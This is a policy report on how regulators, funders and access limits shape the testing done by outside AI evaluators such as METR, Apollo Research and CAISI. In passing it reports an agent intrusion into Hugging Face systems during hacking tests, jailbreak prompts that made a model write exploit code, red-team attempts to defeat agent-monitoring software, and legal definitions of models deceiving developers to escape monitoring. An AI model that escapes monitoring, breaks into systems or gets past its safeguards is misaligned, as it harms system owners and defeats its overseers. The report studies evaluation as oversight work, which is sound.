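| Expects one more point of danger but wants safeguards one point weaker | 0.25 |

Someone who wants stricter rules but has no unusual beliefs about the danger expects a test to push the regulator toward stricter rules as often as toward looser ones, so he gains nothing extra from testing. The most eager tester, whom Che and Kartik call a zealot, believes that the evidence will support the rules he already wants.

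The harm calculation can also include disagreement. With μ = 1, the evaluator buys 3 units of information if he and the regulator agree on how dangerous the model is, 3.8 if he thinks it is one point more dangerous than she does, and 5.25 if he thinks it is two points more dangerous. Each unit she acquires herself still reduces his purchases by one unit, but he starts from a higher level, so she has to acquire more before he stops buying.

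An evaluator who disagrees with the regulator may hide results. Suppose he expects a danger level of 1 and his test gives −1. His own estimate falls to 0, but the regulator, who started at 0, would lower hers to −0.5 if she saw the result. He would rather she stayed at 0, so he tells her he has no result. She knows he might do this, so she treats the lack of a result as a sign that the model is fairly safe. Che and Kartik call this inference prejudice, and it gives him a further reason to test, because he needs evidence to counter it. Disagreement therefore leads to more research but less disclosure. On balance, Che and Kartik find that a decision-maker does better with an adviser who disagrees with her a little than with one who fully agrees.

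METR's policy is to publish every time horizon it is confident in once the model is public. An evaluator that follows this rule can't hide unwelcome results, but it still has a reason to persuade.

Che and Kartik also disagree with Aghion and Tirole about what would happen if the regulator handed over the decision, for example by letting an evaluator's certificate determine whether a model is released. Aghion and Tirole predict more research, because nobody could overrule the evaluator. Their subordinate recommends doing nothing when he is uninformed, so his authority matters only if he learns something. Che and Kartik predict less, because their adviser would act on his existing opinion if he learned nothing, and he would no longer have to persuade anyone. In the example with one point of disagreement, the test would be worth 0.5 to him instead of 1.25. For AI, less research seems more plausible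 for evaluators who already have firm views about which models are dangerous.

### Exaggeration and fear of losing access

An evaluator may exaggerate to get action if the regulator can't check its claims. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) describes an expert who knows local conditions, measured from 0 to 1, and wants a higher budget than the principal does. If their ideal budgets differ by 0.1, she can credibly tell the principal only whether conditions are above or below 0.3. That still reduces the principal's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031. If the gap exceeds 0.25, the principal can't believe anything she says.

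Jain and Roy show that public information can widen this gap. Their expert wants an even larger budget when the economic outlook is good, so an optimistic forecast makes her less credible. A government report about new cyberattacks might make an evaluator want much tighter rules than the regulator does, which would give the regulator more reason to doubt the evaluator's warnings. Jain and Roy assume that the expert already has her information, so their model can't show how much less an evaluator would test if he expected people to doubt him.

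Evaluators can reduce the problem by handing over data that others can check. Repeated dealings also help. In *A Theory of Advocates*, a planner learns over time how accurate an advocate's recommendations are, which gives the advocate less reason to slant them.

Evaluators may also avoid looking for results that would lose them access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR's work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the process, including the offer of a "silent exit option". METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to ask for approval. An evaluator could report honestly and still prefer questions whose answers are unlikely to upset a developer.

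### Which aim fits which evaluator

METR says it has several of these aims. Its stated mission is to find and publish evidence about advanced AI "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes", which is a harm-reduction aim. It also says that its highest priority is for its assessments of companies to be accurate and impartial. Organisations tend to describe themselves favourably, so METR's activities are better evidence of its aims than its statements. METR's *Updates* lists reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, testimony to the US Senate in September 2026, and attempts to defeat the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own AI agents. The testimony was meant to inform lawmakers, and the attacks on monitoring systems exposed weaknesses that the companies could repair.

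Regulation increases testing by an evaluator who cares equally about measuring a model and reducing harm. He buys 2.5 units of testing without a regulator and 3.6 with one at μ = 1. Regulation can crowd out testing if he instead cares about reducing harm and predicting the outcome. At μ = 1, he then buys 3 units whatever weight he gives each goal, as long as the regulator uses his finding. Without a regulator, he buys more than 3 units only if prediction has over 64% of the weight, so regulation reduces his testing only in that case.

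METR also says in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that how much auditing it takes on will depend partly on whether governments want to run audits in-house and how well governments or other evaluators perform them. Its top priority is to develop the science of evaluation. If a capable government institute took over the audits, METR would presumably spend more time on that science, and its total research might not fall.

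A commercial auditor also wants to win next year's contract. If regulators award the contracts and can recognise good work, they can reward auditors who find what the regulators' own staff missed. An auditor chosen by the developer has less reason to look for such things.

Assessments of future risk may be the work most exposed to Nieto-Barthaburu's effect. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set the goal of regularly assessing whether the AI industry as a whole poses a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems. If a government was likely to detect and correct most problems within that period, the risk would be low whatever METR found inside the companies, and a forecaster who wanted only to be right would have little reason to investigate. METR could avoid this by forecasting what the risk would be if current safeguards and laws did not change.

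## Who pays AI evaluators and what they are allowed to see

Every evaluator needs money, and it needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. If either is scarce, a regulator may weaken the incentive to test without visibly changing how much evaluators test, and a regulator who secures better access for them may increase testing.

### Where the money comes from

Developers do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's abilities and safety. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal and the other 166 or so were by outsiders. The same few outside evaluators test models from several developers, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. Their funding comes largely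 from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than expected by chance.

These figures cover only what developers, evaluators and funders disclose. A count of evaluations is also a poor measure of effort, because an afternoon's benchmark run may count as much as a month-long investigation.

The outside organisations are small. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that evaluation nonprofits and government institutes together had a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, had 15 to 20. Both have since grown. METR now lists more than 25 technical staff, and Apollo Research's *Apollo Update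 May 2026* (2026) announced a San Francisco office with three people and a target of at least ten by the end of the year.

METR's budget is harder to establish. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, an AI-written profile of the charity, gives revenue of $13.6 million and expenses of $8.2 million for 2025. If those figures are right, METR took in $5.4 million more than it spent, and money was not its only constraint that year.

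METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from people who work at frontier developers, as its *Why donate?* explains. *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, an earlier forum post seeking donations for METR, said that it would accept gifts from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. The same post said that hiring was the main constraint on METR's research, and that fundraising constrained hiring because METR competes for staff with the companies it assesses.

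Donations pay for most of METR's work. Its donors include foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. METR also accepts large amounts of free credits for using AI companies' models. Adan and colleagues treat such credits differently from grants when they assess who controls an evaluator's resources. A grant belongs to the evaluator for the period it covers, whereas a company can withdraw credits at any time.

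Epoch AI, a nonprofit that runs benchmarks and studies trends in AI, does work for developers and depends heavily on one donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. The listed donations with stated amounts total about $50 million since 2022, and Coefficient Giving provided 96% of that. Epoch AI has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, developed a mathematics benchmark with OpenAI, and advised the EU AI Office and the British government. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants and uses the profits mainly to subsidise its public research. It also holds some semiconductor and AI shares, so it gains a little when the industry does well.

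Apollo Research (2026) went further towards the market when it announced in January that it would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. It doubted that a nonprofit could meet the growing demand for its evaluations and research. Investors paid for a new team that builds tools for monitoring AI agents, while philanthropy still supports some of the research. The company reserved two board seats for directors who may put the mission ahead of other considerations. It has named the first and will add the second when the board grows from three seats to six.

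### When the audited company pays

*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they assess may end up approving whatever those companies do. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, for example, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for audits and $27 million for consulting, so a critical audit would have put both fees at risk. Evaluators have responded to this danger by proposing minimum conditions for independent work. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), these cover access to models, pay that depends on the result, and when an evaluator should step aside.

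A legal duty to hire an auditor can make this problem worse. A developer that needs a certificate but does not want bad news has no reason to pay for much precision, and an auditor on a fixed fee has no reason to provide more precision than the client wants. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that broader requirements could produce more audits but also encourage auditors to churn out poor ones. Audits would then be less precise on average, but for a different reason than in Nieto-Barthaburu's model, since this could happen even if the regulator had no information of her own and never acted on any danger.

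Insurers, regulators, business customers or an industry levy could fund the auditors instead. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pool money in a common fund, since philanthropy is too unpredictable and small to support the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds too little evidence to recommend any one of these arrangements but considers payment by insurers or regulators especially promising, because they care more about accurate assessments than about satisfying a client.

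Because of the forecaster's problem, regulation can weaken insurers' incentive to pay for tests. An insurer pays for harm that occurs after the regulator has acted, so it cares about the outcome y rather than the state θ. If a well-informed regulator is likely to remove most of the danger, the insurer has less reason to pay for tests that would reveal it. Insurers may therefore employ more honest auditors than developers do, but regulation may also discourage them more than any other payer. A regulator could avoid this by paying auditors from a pooled fund and asking them to measure θ.

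### Two investigations with very different access

METR carried out two investigations in 2026 that show how much access can vary, even for the same evaluator.

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It also received non-public information, such as details of incidents and of how the companies used these models themselves. One researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the software that monitors the company's AI agents for misconduct. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the breadth of the analysis and the depth of this access allowed METR to reach a conclusion about risk without the caveats that its earlier projects had needed. METR still relied on the companies' own statements on some points, for instance that they had not deliberately trained their models' written reasoning to look legible.

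The second investigation followed an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They had seven agreed questions to answer. The agreed scope excluded how effective OpenAI's safeguards were and how the behaviour arose in training.

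The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, although OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask for data. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning. METR stated that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. It also admitted that worries about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced its drafting and editing.

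OpenAI later loosened some limits. It had planned a single two-day visit, but invited the team back twice after METR questioned how the data had been selected and then pointed out that they were incomplete. The number of agent transcripts rose from about 285 to about 1,300, and OpenAI let the team use its models for analysis at ten times the original rate. The additional data helped the team correct mistakes. For example, the team had first thought a recurring word in the agents' messages was the name of a project phase, and learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent.

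This history is good evidence that the developer, not a lack of interest at METR, was limiting the research. METR asked for more data and faster analysis, and used both when it got them. It also accepted extra visits, which an evaluator with all the information it wanted would have turned down.

The case also shows how much free access can be worth. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of model time in the six days, all provided by OpenAI. If Impala's figure for METR's expenses is right, that is about a twentieth of what METR spends in a year. But the analysis was less independent because the team relied on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read transcripts that were too long for people to read. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. METR found that Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. Buying more of the same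 analysis would not average out errors of that kind.

### What access can buy

Better access helps auditors more with some questions than with others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much it helps by simulating three kinds of audit. In each, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could access, how many queries or responses it had to work with, and how large the probe was, which was their measure of computing power.

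The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues built 1,650 small models and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. For reasonably large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

Suppose a model approves half the applicants in each group, and an auditor compares the approval rates in two samples of equal size. With n queries across both samples, the estimated difference has variance 1/n and therefore precision n. Each query adds one unit of precision, and the price of precision is constant, as in the worked examples with c = 0.04. An auditor with this task needs money for queries much more than it needs a right to inspect the model's internals.

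In the second task, the probe had to detect when the developer cheated by reporting the model's response to a different input, chosen to make the false answer look plausible. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by how often it ranked a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the model's final answers, the probe scored about 0.5 regardless of its size or how many queries it made. The score rose by 0.08 when the probe could see the raw number behind each answer, and by roughly another 0.11 when it could see the hidden layers, the intermediate calculations between input and output.

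The third task used four large language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The probe classified each reply as a lie or not, and both access and data helped. The next table gives the average scores.

| What the probe could see | With 100 transcripts | With 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A probe given one hidden layer and 100 transcripts scored slightly higher than a probe given no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score, and making the probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035. A developer could therefore give the auditor most of the benefit of full access while revealing only a small part of the model. However, the results varied between models. For one made by the French company Mistral, deeper layers kept improving the score, and extra data could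 replace hidden layers.

More access and data did little to help the probe detect unfamiliar kinds of lies. With full access and the most data, its average score was 0.99 for the kind of lie it was trained on and 0.67 for other kinds. More data often made the score for other kinds slightly worse, perhaps because the probe fit its training examples too closely. An evaluator can therefore spend a lot to detect familiar lies precisely and still detect other kinds poorly.

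These experiments are only a rough guide to real audits. Goyal and colleagues knew the right answers in advance, the first two tasks used tiny models, and a better method might achieve more with the same resources. But the experiments do show two ways access can affect research. In the lie-detection task, access mostly lowered the cost of reaching a given level of quality by reducing the number of transcripts needed. In the cheating task, lack of access limited the quality researchers could reach, however much they spent.

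### A limit on precision

Nieto-Barthaburu's forecaster can buy as much precision as he is willing to pay for. Suppose instead that the developer limits him to one unit, for example by allowing only a few days of testing. The calculations from here on are original to this report and use t = 1 and c = 0.04 unless stated otherwise.

| Regulator | Precision the forecaster wants | Precision he gets | What he would pay to remove the limit |
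|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 0.18 |
| μ = 1, h = 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.005 |
| μ = 1, h = 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The regulator in the second row doesn't reduce the forecaster's research, because the forecaster still wants to do more than he is allowed, but the better-informed regulator in the third row does. At μ = 1, research starts to fall when the regulator's precision h passes 1.5. Anyone who looked only at the amount of testing would see no crowding out when h is below 1.5 and a rapid decline above it.

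The last column shows an effect that appears earlier. Without a regulator, the forecaster would pay up to 0.18 to have the limit removed, more than four times what he spends on the tests he is allowed. With a regulator for whom μ = h = 1, he would pay almost nothing. Regulation could therefore make evaluators less willing to spend months negotiating for better access, even if the number of tests stays the same. If developers give access mainly to evaluators who press for it, the limit would stay low.

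A limit also hides crowding-in. The evaluator who wants to reduce harm through the regulator would buy nothing if the regulator never acted and 3 units if μ = h = 1. Under the limit he gets only 1 unit, which is what he would already want at μ = 0.2. If the regulator's strength increases further, he has more reason to test but still gets only 1 unit.

The limits seem tight in practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* reported that outside evaluators rarely had access to a model more than a few weeks before launch, and often had only days. They also struggled with software faults, limits on query speed, and models that changed during the test. Such limits matter much less for models already public, which an evaluator can test for as long as it can afford to.

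### A lower price

Regulation can also make testing cheaper, for instance through a law that gives evaluators a right of access. If such a law cut the price of precision to a quarter, from 0.04 to 0.01, the forecaster facing a regulator with μ = h = 1 would buy

0.5/√0.01 − 1 = 4 units,

the same as without any regulation, instead of 1.5. The regulator has cut the value of research to a quarter, and the law has cut its price by the same proportion.

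In general, the forecaster returns to his original purchase if the price falls to (1 − μH)² of what it was. With a weaker regulator (μ = 0.4, h = 1), a fall to 64% is enough. With a better-informed one (μ = 1, h = 3), the price would have to fall to about 6%, and a right of access alone seems unlikely to lower it that far.

Other evaluators would respond even more to the lower price. One who wants to measure the model would buy 9 units instead of 4, and one who wants to reduce harm would buy 8 instead of 3 when μ = h = 1.

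Spending is a poor guide to how much research gets done. The forecaster spends 0.16 on research without a regulator, 0.06 with one, and 0.04 once the law has reduced the price of research. In that last step, his research rises from 1.5 units back to 4 even though he spends less. An evaluator's budget could therefore shrink after a new law without any loss of information, or grow without any gain in information if developers stopped giving away model time.

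### Organisations that spend what they are given

The forecaster weighs the value of each unit of research against its cost to him. A nonprofit, by contrast, receives donations for testing and has no owners to pay any surplus to. It may keep a reserve, as METR seems to have done in 2025, but it eventually spends the grant on its mission. A regulator who makes testing less valuable therefore has little effect on how much a nonprofit tests this year, though she can affect which risks it tests for and how much donors give next time.

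Suppose a nonprofit has a grant that pays for four units of precision. It wants to predict the harm from two risks, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and considers errors about either equally bad. Without a regulator, it buys two units for each. Now suppose a regulator begins to deal with cyberattacks only.

| Regulator's response to cyberattacks | Units spent on cyberattacks | Units spent on loss of control |
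|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| μ = 1, h = 1 | 1 | 3 |
| μ = 1, h = 3 | 0.2 | 3.8 |

The total stays at four. Work on cyberattacks almost disappears in the last row, which could be a loss if the regulator uses outside research on cyberattacks. If she doesn't, society probably gains when the nonprofit studies the risk that nobody else is handling.

A nonprofit that wanted to reduce harm through the regulator would instead spend all four units on research into cyberattacks as soon as she began to act on its findings, because research on loss of control would change nothing. Similarly, according to UK AISI, the French evaluation institute INESIA advises evaluators with limited resources to begin by asking what decision their work will inform, for whom, and what results would change the next step.

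Evaluators sometimes change topics for reasons unrelated to regulation. In May 2026 Apollo Research made evaluations its second priority, behind research on how scheming arises in models, on the grounds that tests of today's models can't reveal what the next generation will do. Someone who counted evaluations before and after a new law might easily mistake such a decision for crowding out.

Donors also have a large say in what evaluators study. Coefficient Giving invited proposals on harder tests of AI agents, the science of evaluation, and better ways for outsiders to get access. The tests had to concern global catastrophic risks, and Coefficient Giving was particularly interested in agents that could do AI research, attack computer systems, undermine human oversight or adapt to hostile environments.

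The same call for proposals suggests that government activity can attract donors. Coefficient Giving argued that governments and regulators lacked the reliable measurements they needed of what AI can do. It added that the British and American AI safety institutes had used benchmarks from its earlier funding round to test models before release. A donor who funds tests to inform governments would have less reason to pay for them if governments ignored the results, and might also give less if governments developed equally good tests themselves.

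### When government money replaces donations

A government can also affect donors by paying evaluators directly. The theory of this effect concerns public goods, such as published test results, which benefit everyone, including people who did not pay for them.

In 1983 the economist Peter Warr showed that moving income from one donor to another does not change the total supply of a public good, because the donor who gains income gives more by exactly as much as the other gives less. Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian showed in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986) that this holds as long as no donor loses more than he was giving. The same reasoning applies when a government taxes donors and spends the money on the public good, because it gives on their behalf what they would have given anyway.

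Suppose two donors have $9 million each, and each one's satisfaction is the money he keeps multiplied by the total testing budget. Each gives $3 million, so evaluators receive $6 million. The government then taxes each donor $1 million and gives evaluators the $2 million. Each donor now does best by giving $2 million, so evaluators still receive $6 million.

Crowding out is incomplete if the tax falls on people who don't donate, because the donors are then no poorer than before and spend part of what the grant saves them on more testing. It is also incomplete if donors enjoy giving for its own sake, which James Andreoni called "warm glow" in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990), because they don't see a tax as a perfect substitute for a gift. The table shows all three cases, in millions of dollars. In the third, the donor's satisfaction is also multiplied by the square root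 of his own gift.

| Donors' motive and source of the grant | Total before the grant | Donations after the grant | Total after the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want more testing; the tax falls on them | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Want more testing; the tax falls on others | 6 | 4.67 | 6.67 |
| Also enjoy giving; the tax falls on them | 9 | 7.56 | 9.56 |

The second case is probably the closest to AI evaluation, because government grants come from general taxation and most donations come from a few foundations and wealthy individuals. Even so, two-thirds of the grant in this example replaces private money.

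In all three cases donors know about the grant and decide to give less. Andreoni and Abigail Payne suspected that charities also change their behaviour. They found in *Do Government Grants to Private Charities Crowd Out Giving or Fund-Raising?* (2003) that arts and social service organisations cut their fundraising considerably after receiving government grants. In *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* (2011), they compared the two explanations using data on more than 8,000 American charities. A dollar of government grants reduced private donations by about 75 cents, nearly all of it because the charities cut their fundraising.

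That is far more crowding out than in other non-experimental studies, which on average found a slight increase in donations. Crowding out is hard to measure partly because a popular cause may attract both grants and donations, so the two can rise together even if grants discourage donors. Andreoni and Payne tried to remove this effect by studying changes in grants that were unrelated to a charity's popularity.

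By their estimate, an evaluator that won a $1 million government grant would have $250,000 more in income, plus whatever it saved on fundraising. Its private donations would fall by $750,000 because it had stopped asking for them, not because donors had lost interest, so it could avoid much of that loss by continuing to ask. A government could help by making its grant conditional on private contributions.

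The estimate may not suit evaluators that depend on a few large donors. Many charities in Andreoni and Payne's data had to keep appealing to the public, whereas Epoch AI gets nearly all its listed donations from one foundation. That foundation can study Epoch AI's accounts and reduce a grant if the government has already covered the cost. It may then give the money to another evaluator. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, a nonprofit that tests how easily people can defeat AI safeguards announces that it has also attracted large sums. Donations to one evaluator could therefore fall by 75 cents for each dollar of government money while total spending on evaluation rose by nearly the full dollar.

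METR's contract with the European AI Office provides only a small part of its income, so the contract can't have displaced much private money so far.

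## How strongly regulators respond and how much they know

In Nieto-Barthaburu's model, a regulator discourages research only if she is both willing to act and well informed. With t = 1 and c = 0.04, the forecaster cuts his purchase of information from 4 units to 2 when μH reaches 0.4. A regulator whose private information is as precise as public information reaches that level by offsetting 80% of the danger she expects. If her information were four times as precise, offsetting 50% would be enough.

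No statute specifies μ or h, so placing a real government on either scale is a judgement. An evaluator has to guess μ from how an authority is likely to behave, and an authority that could ban models but almost never would has a low μ. Guessing h is harder because it covers only unpublished information that reaches the person who decides.

### What the US government knows

The main federal tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the standards agency within the Commerce Department. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before release. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, CAISI's older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI have been updated and remain in place, bringing the total to five developers.

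CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, so it can measure what a model can do as well as what its safeguards allow. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements permit classified testing.

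Few outside evaluators get access like this, which is a reason to put h fairly high, though CAISI's limited resources point to a lower value. The center has about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, while the think tank IFP estimates that even a minimal version would need $26 million a year. Two-thirds of CAISI's money comes from Congress, which allotted "up to" $10 million, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ. The rest is half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. The UK AI Security Institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The UK institute reported more than 100 technical staff, so CAISI probably employs a few dozen people.

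What CAISI learns also depends on developers' consent. In 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make developers of high-risk models share their red-teaming results (Ho, Martin and Tagal, *The Law of Evaluation*, 2026). President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the current agreements are voluntary.

In June 2026, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models, according to Transformer. A senator wrote to two White House officials about the reports that month (U.S. Senate, 2026). In the model's terms, the ban moves CAISI's new findings from public information (t) to the regulator's private information (h). When the expected response is weak, this makes outside evaluators test slightly more, but only because they must repeat work CAISI has already done.

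### Federal promises without penalties

Three federal measures from 2026 cover testing of frontier models, and companies can decline all of them. The first, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is an executive order of 2 June that directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing a model to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance.

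Outside evaluators have no formal role in this process. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models by it, which leaves no outside expert to catch mistakes. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so an evaluator who studies whether AI systems might escape human control can't assume that the government learns anything about that risk from it.

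The second measure is a voluntary testing framework. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the framework, but did not disclose the document, the metrics or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). An evaluator who hopes to influence the government therefore can't tell which results would matter.

The third is an accord with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. At its announcement on 29 September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

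Early in December the companies agreed to deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. No deadline applies to the auditors' work itself, so a company could hire an auditor on time and give it nothing to examine until summer.

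Existing evaluators may not get these contracts. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the established safety groups too close to the leading companies. Critics have singled out people at METR, among others, for such ties. The alternatives include consultancies such as Booz Allen. Its head of AI told Curi that many evaluations look only at performance and omit, for example, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities.

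### The report that took two models offline

The government acted very forcefully in June 2026 despite its weak formal powers. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model: Claude Fable 5 for general use, with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 for a few organisations that defend computer systems. Amazon's researchers found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

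On 11 June Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the matter to the White House, and officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. A letter from the Commerce Secretary on 12 June required Anthropic to get government approval before making the models available to foreigners, including its own foreign employees, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

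The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had by then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests than before.

Officials considered Amazon's findings sufficient proof of a security risk, according to IAPP. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm and had read Amazon's paper, also denied that the paper showed a jailbreak, as Ma (2026) reported in *It's not a jailbreak*. The order did not cover OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues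 that GPT-5.5 offered much the same capability.

The report may not have been the only cause of the order. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes another motive, and Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened export controls weeks earlier over a foreign company's access to Mythos. Amazon was also not a disinterested tester, since it is an investor in Anthropic. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, but Transformer reports that it had little influence on the decision. If that is right, much of what the government knew did not reach the people who made the decision, and the relevant h was lower than CAISI's own.

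No other case of an outside test leading a government to restrict a frontier model has as detailed a public record. Other cases may exist, because governments often don't reveal what prompted a decision. It is just as hard to find clear examples of governments ignoring a finding. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and in mid-September Curi described the White House as carrying on mostly as usual. The accord followed eleven days later, but there is no evidence that METR's work led to it. We can't estimate μ from one case, because it doesn't show how often outside findings lead to action.

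The government's response seems hard to predict, which matters most to an evaluator who wants to reduce harm through the regulator. Suppose he thinks the government has a one-in-five chance of offsetting all the danger it infers, and will otherwise do nothing. The share it offsets then has mean μ = 0.2 and variance σ² = 0.16. With t = h = 1 and c = 0.04, he buys 0.24 units of precision. If the government always offset a fifth of the danger, he would buy 1 unit.

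The possibility of overreaction is worse. If he expects a one-in-ten chance that the government will offset twice the danger, and otherwise nothing, μ is again 0.2 but σ² rises to 0.36. The value of his research, which is proportional to 2μ − μ² − σ², is then zero, because the harm that better information would do when the government overreacts cancels the small chance that it does good. An evaluator who accepts Anthropic's account may see withdrawing a model from everyone because of a narrow finding as an overreaction, while one who accepts the government's account would see it as proportionate.

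Developers may react to such an episode before evaluators do. Security Affairs called this the first use of export controls to pull a commercial AI model from the market, and warned that any disclosed flaw could now trigger the same response. Ben Murphy, a scholar whom Ma quotes, expected developers to keep more models in-house and to talk less with the government about vulnerabilities. That would limit what outsiders can test, even if they wanted to do more.

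Anthropic's response went partly the other way. It announced a programme through which outside researchers can submit jailbreaks, and began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The draft scale has four criteria: how much the technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone could find the technique. If governments adopted such a scale, evaluators could predict which findings would bring a response. In the model, this would lower σ² and so encourage an evaluator who wants to reduce harm to invest, even if the average response were no stronger.

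### What an outsider can set off under state law

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers (more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office.

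However, the definition of an incident leaves out most of what evaluators find. It covers harm that has already happened, such as deaths after a developer loses control of a model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and doesn't happen in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour. A test showing that a model could help a novice make a virus does not count as an incident.

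Such a test could still matter indirectly. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. If a developer had assured the public that its model gave no such help, the attorney general could use the test as evidence and seek up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company the rule covers. When developers release a new frontier model, the law also requires them to disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing its catastrophic risks, even if none did.

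New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. Here too the duties fall on the developer, and an outside evaluator's finding is useful mainly as evidence that a developer broke a commitment or failed to report something.

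Illinois's SB 315 differs because it creates work for evaluators directly. It requires annual independent audits starting in 2028, whether or not an outsider has raised a concern.

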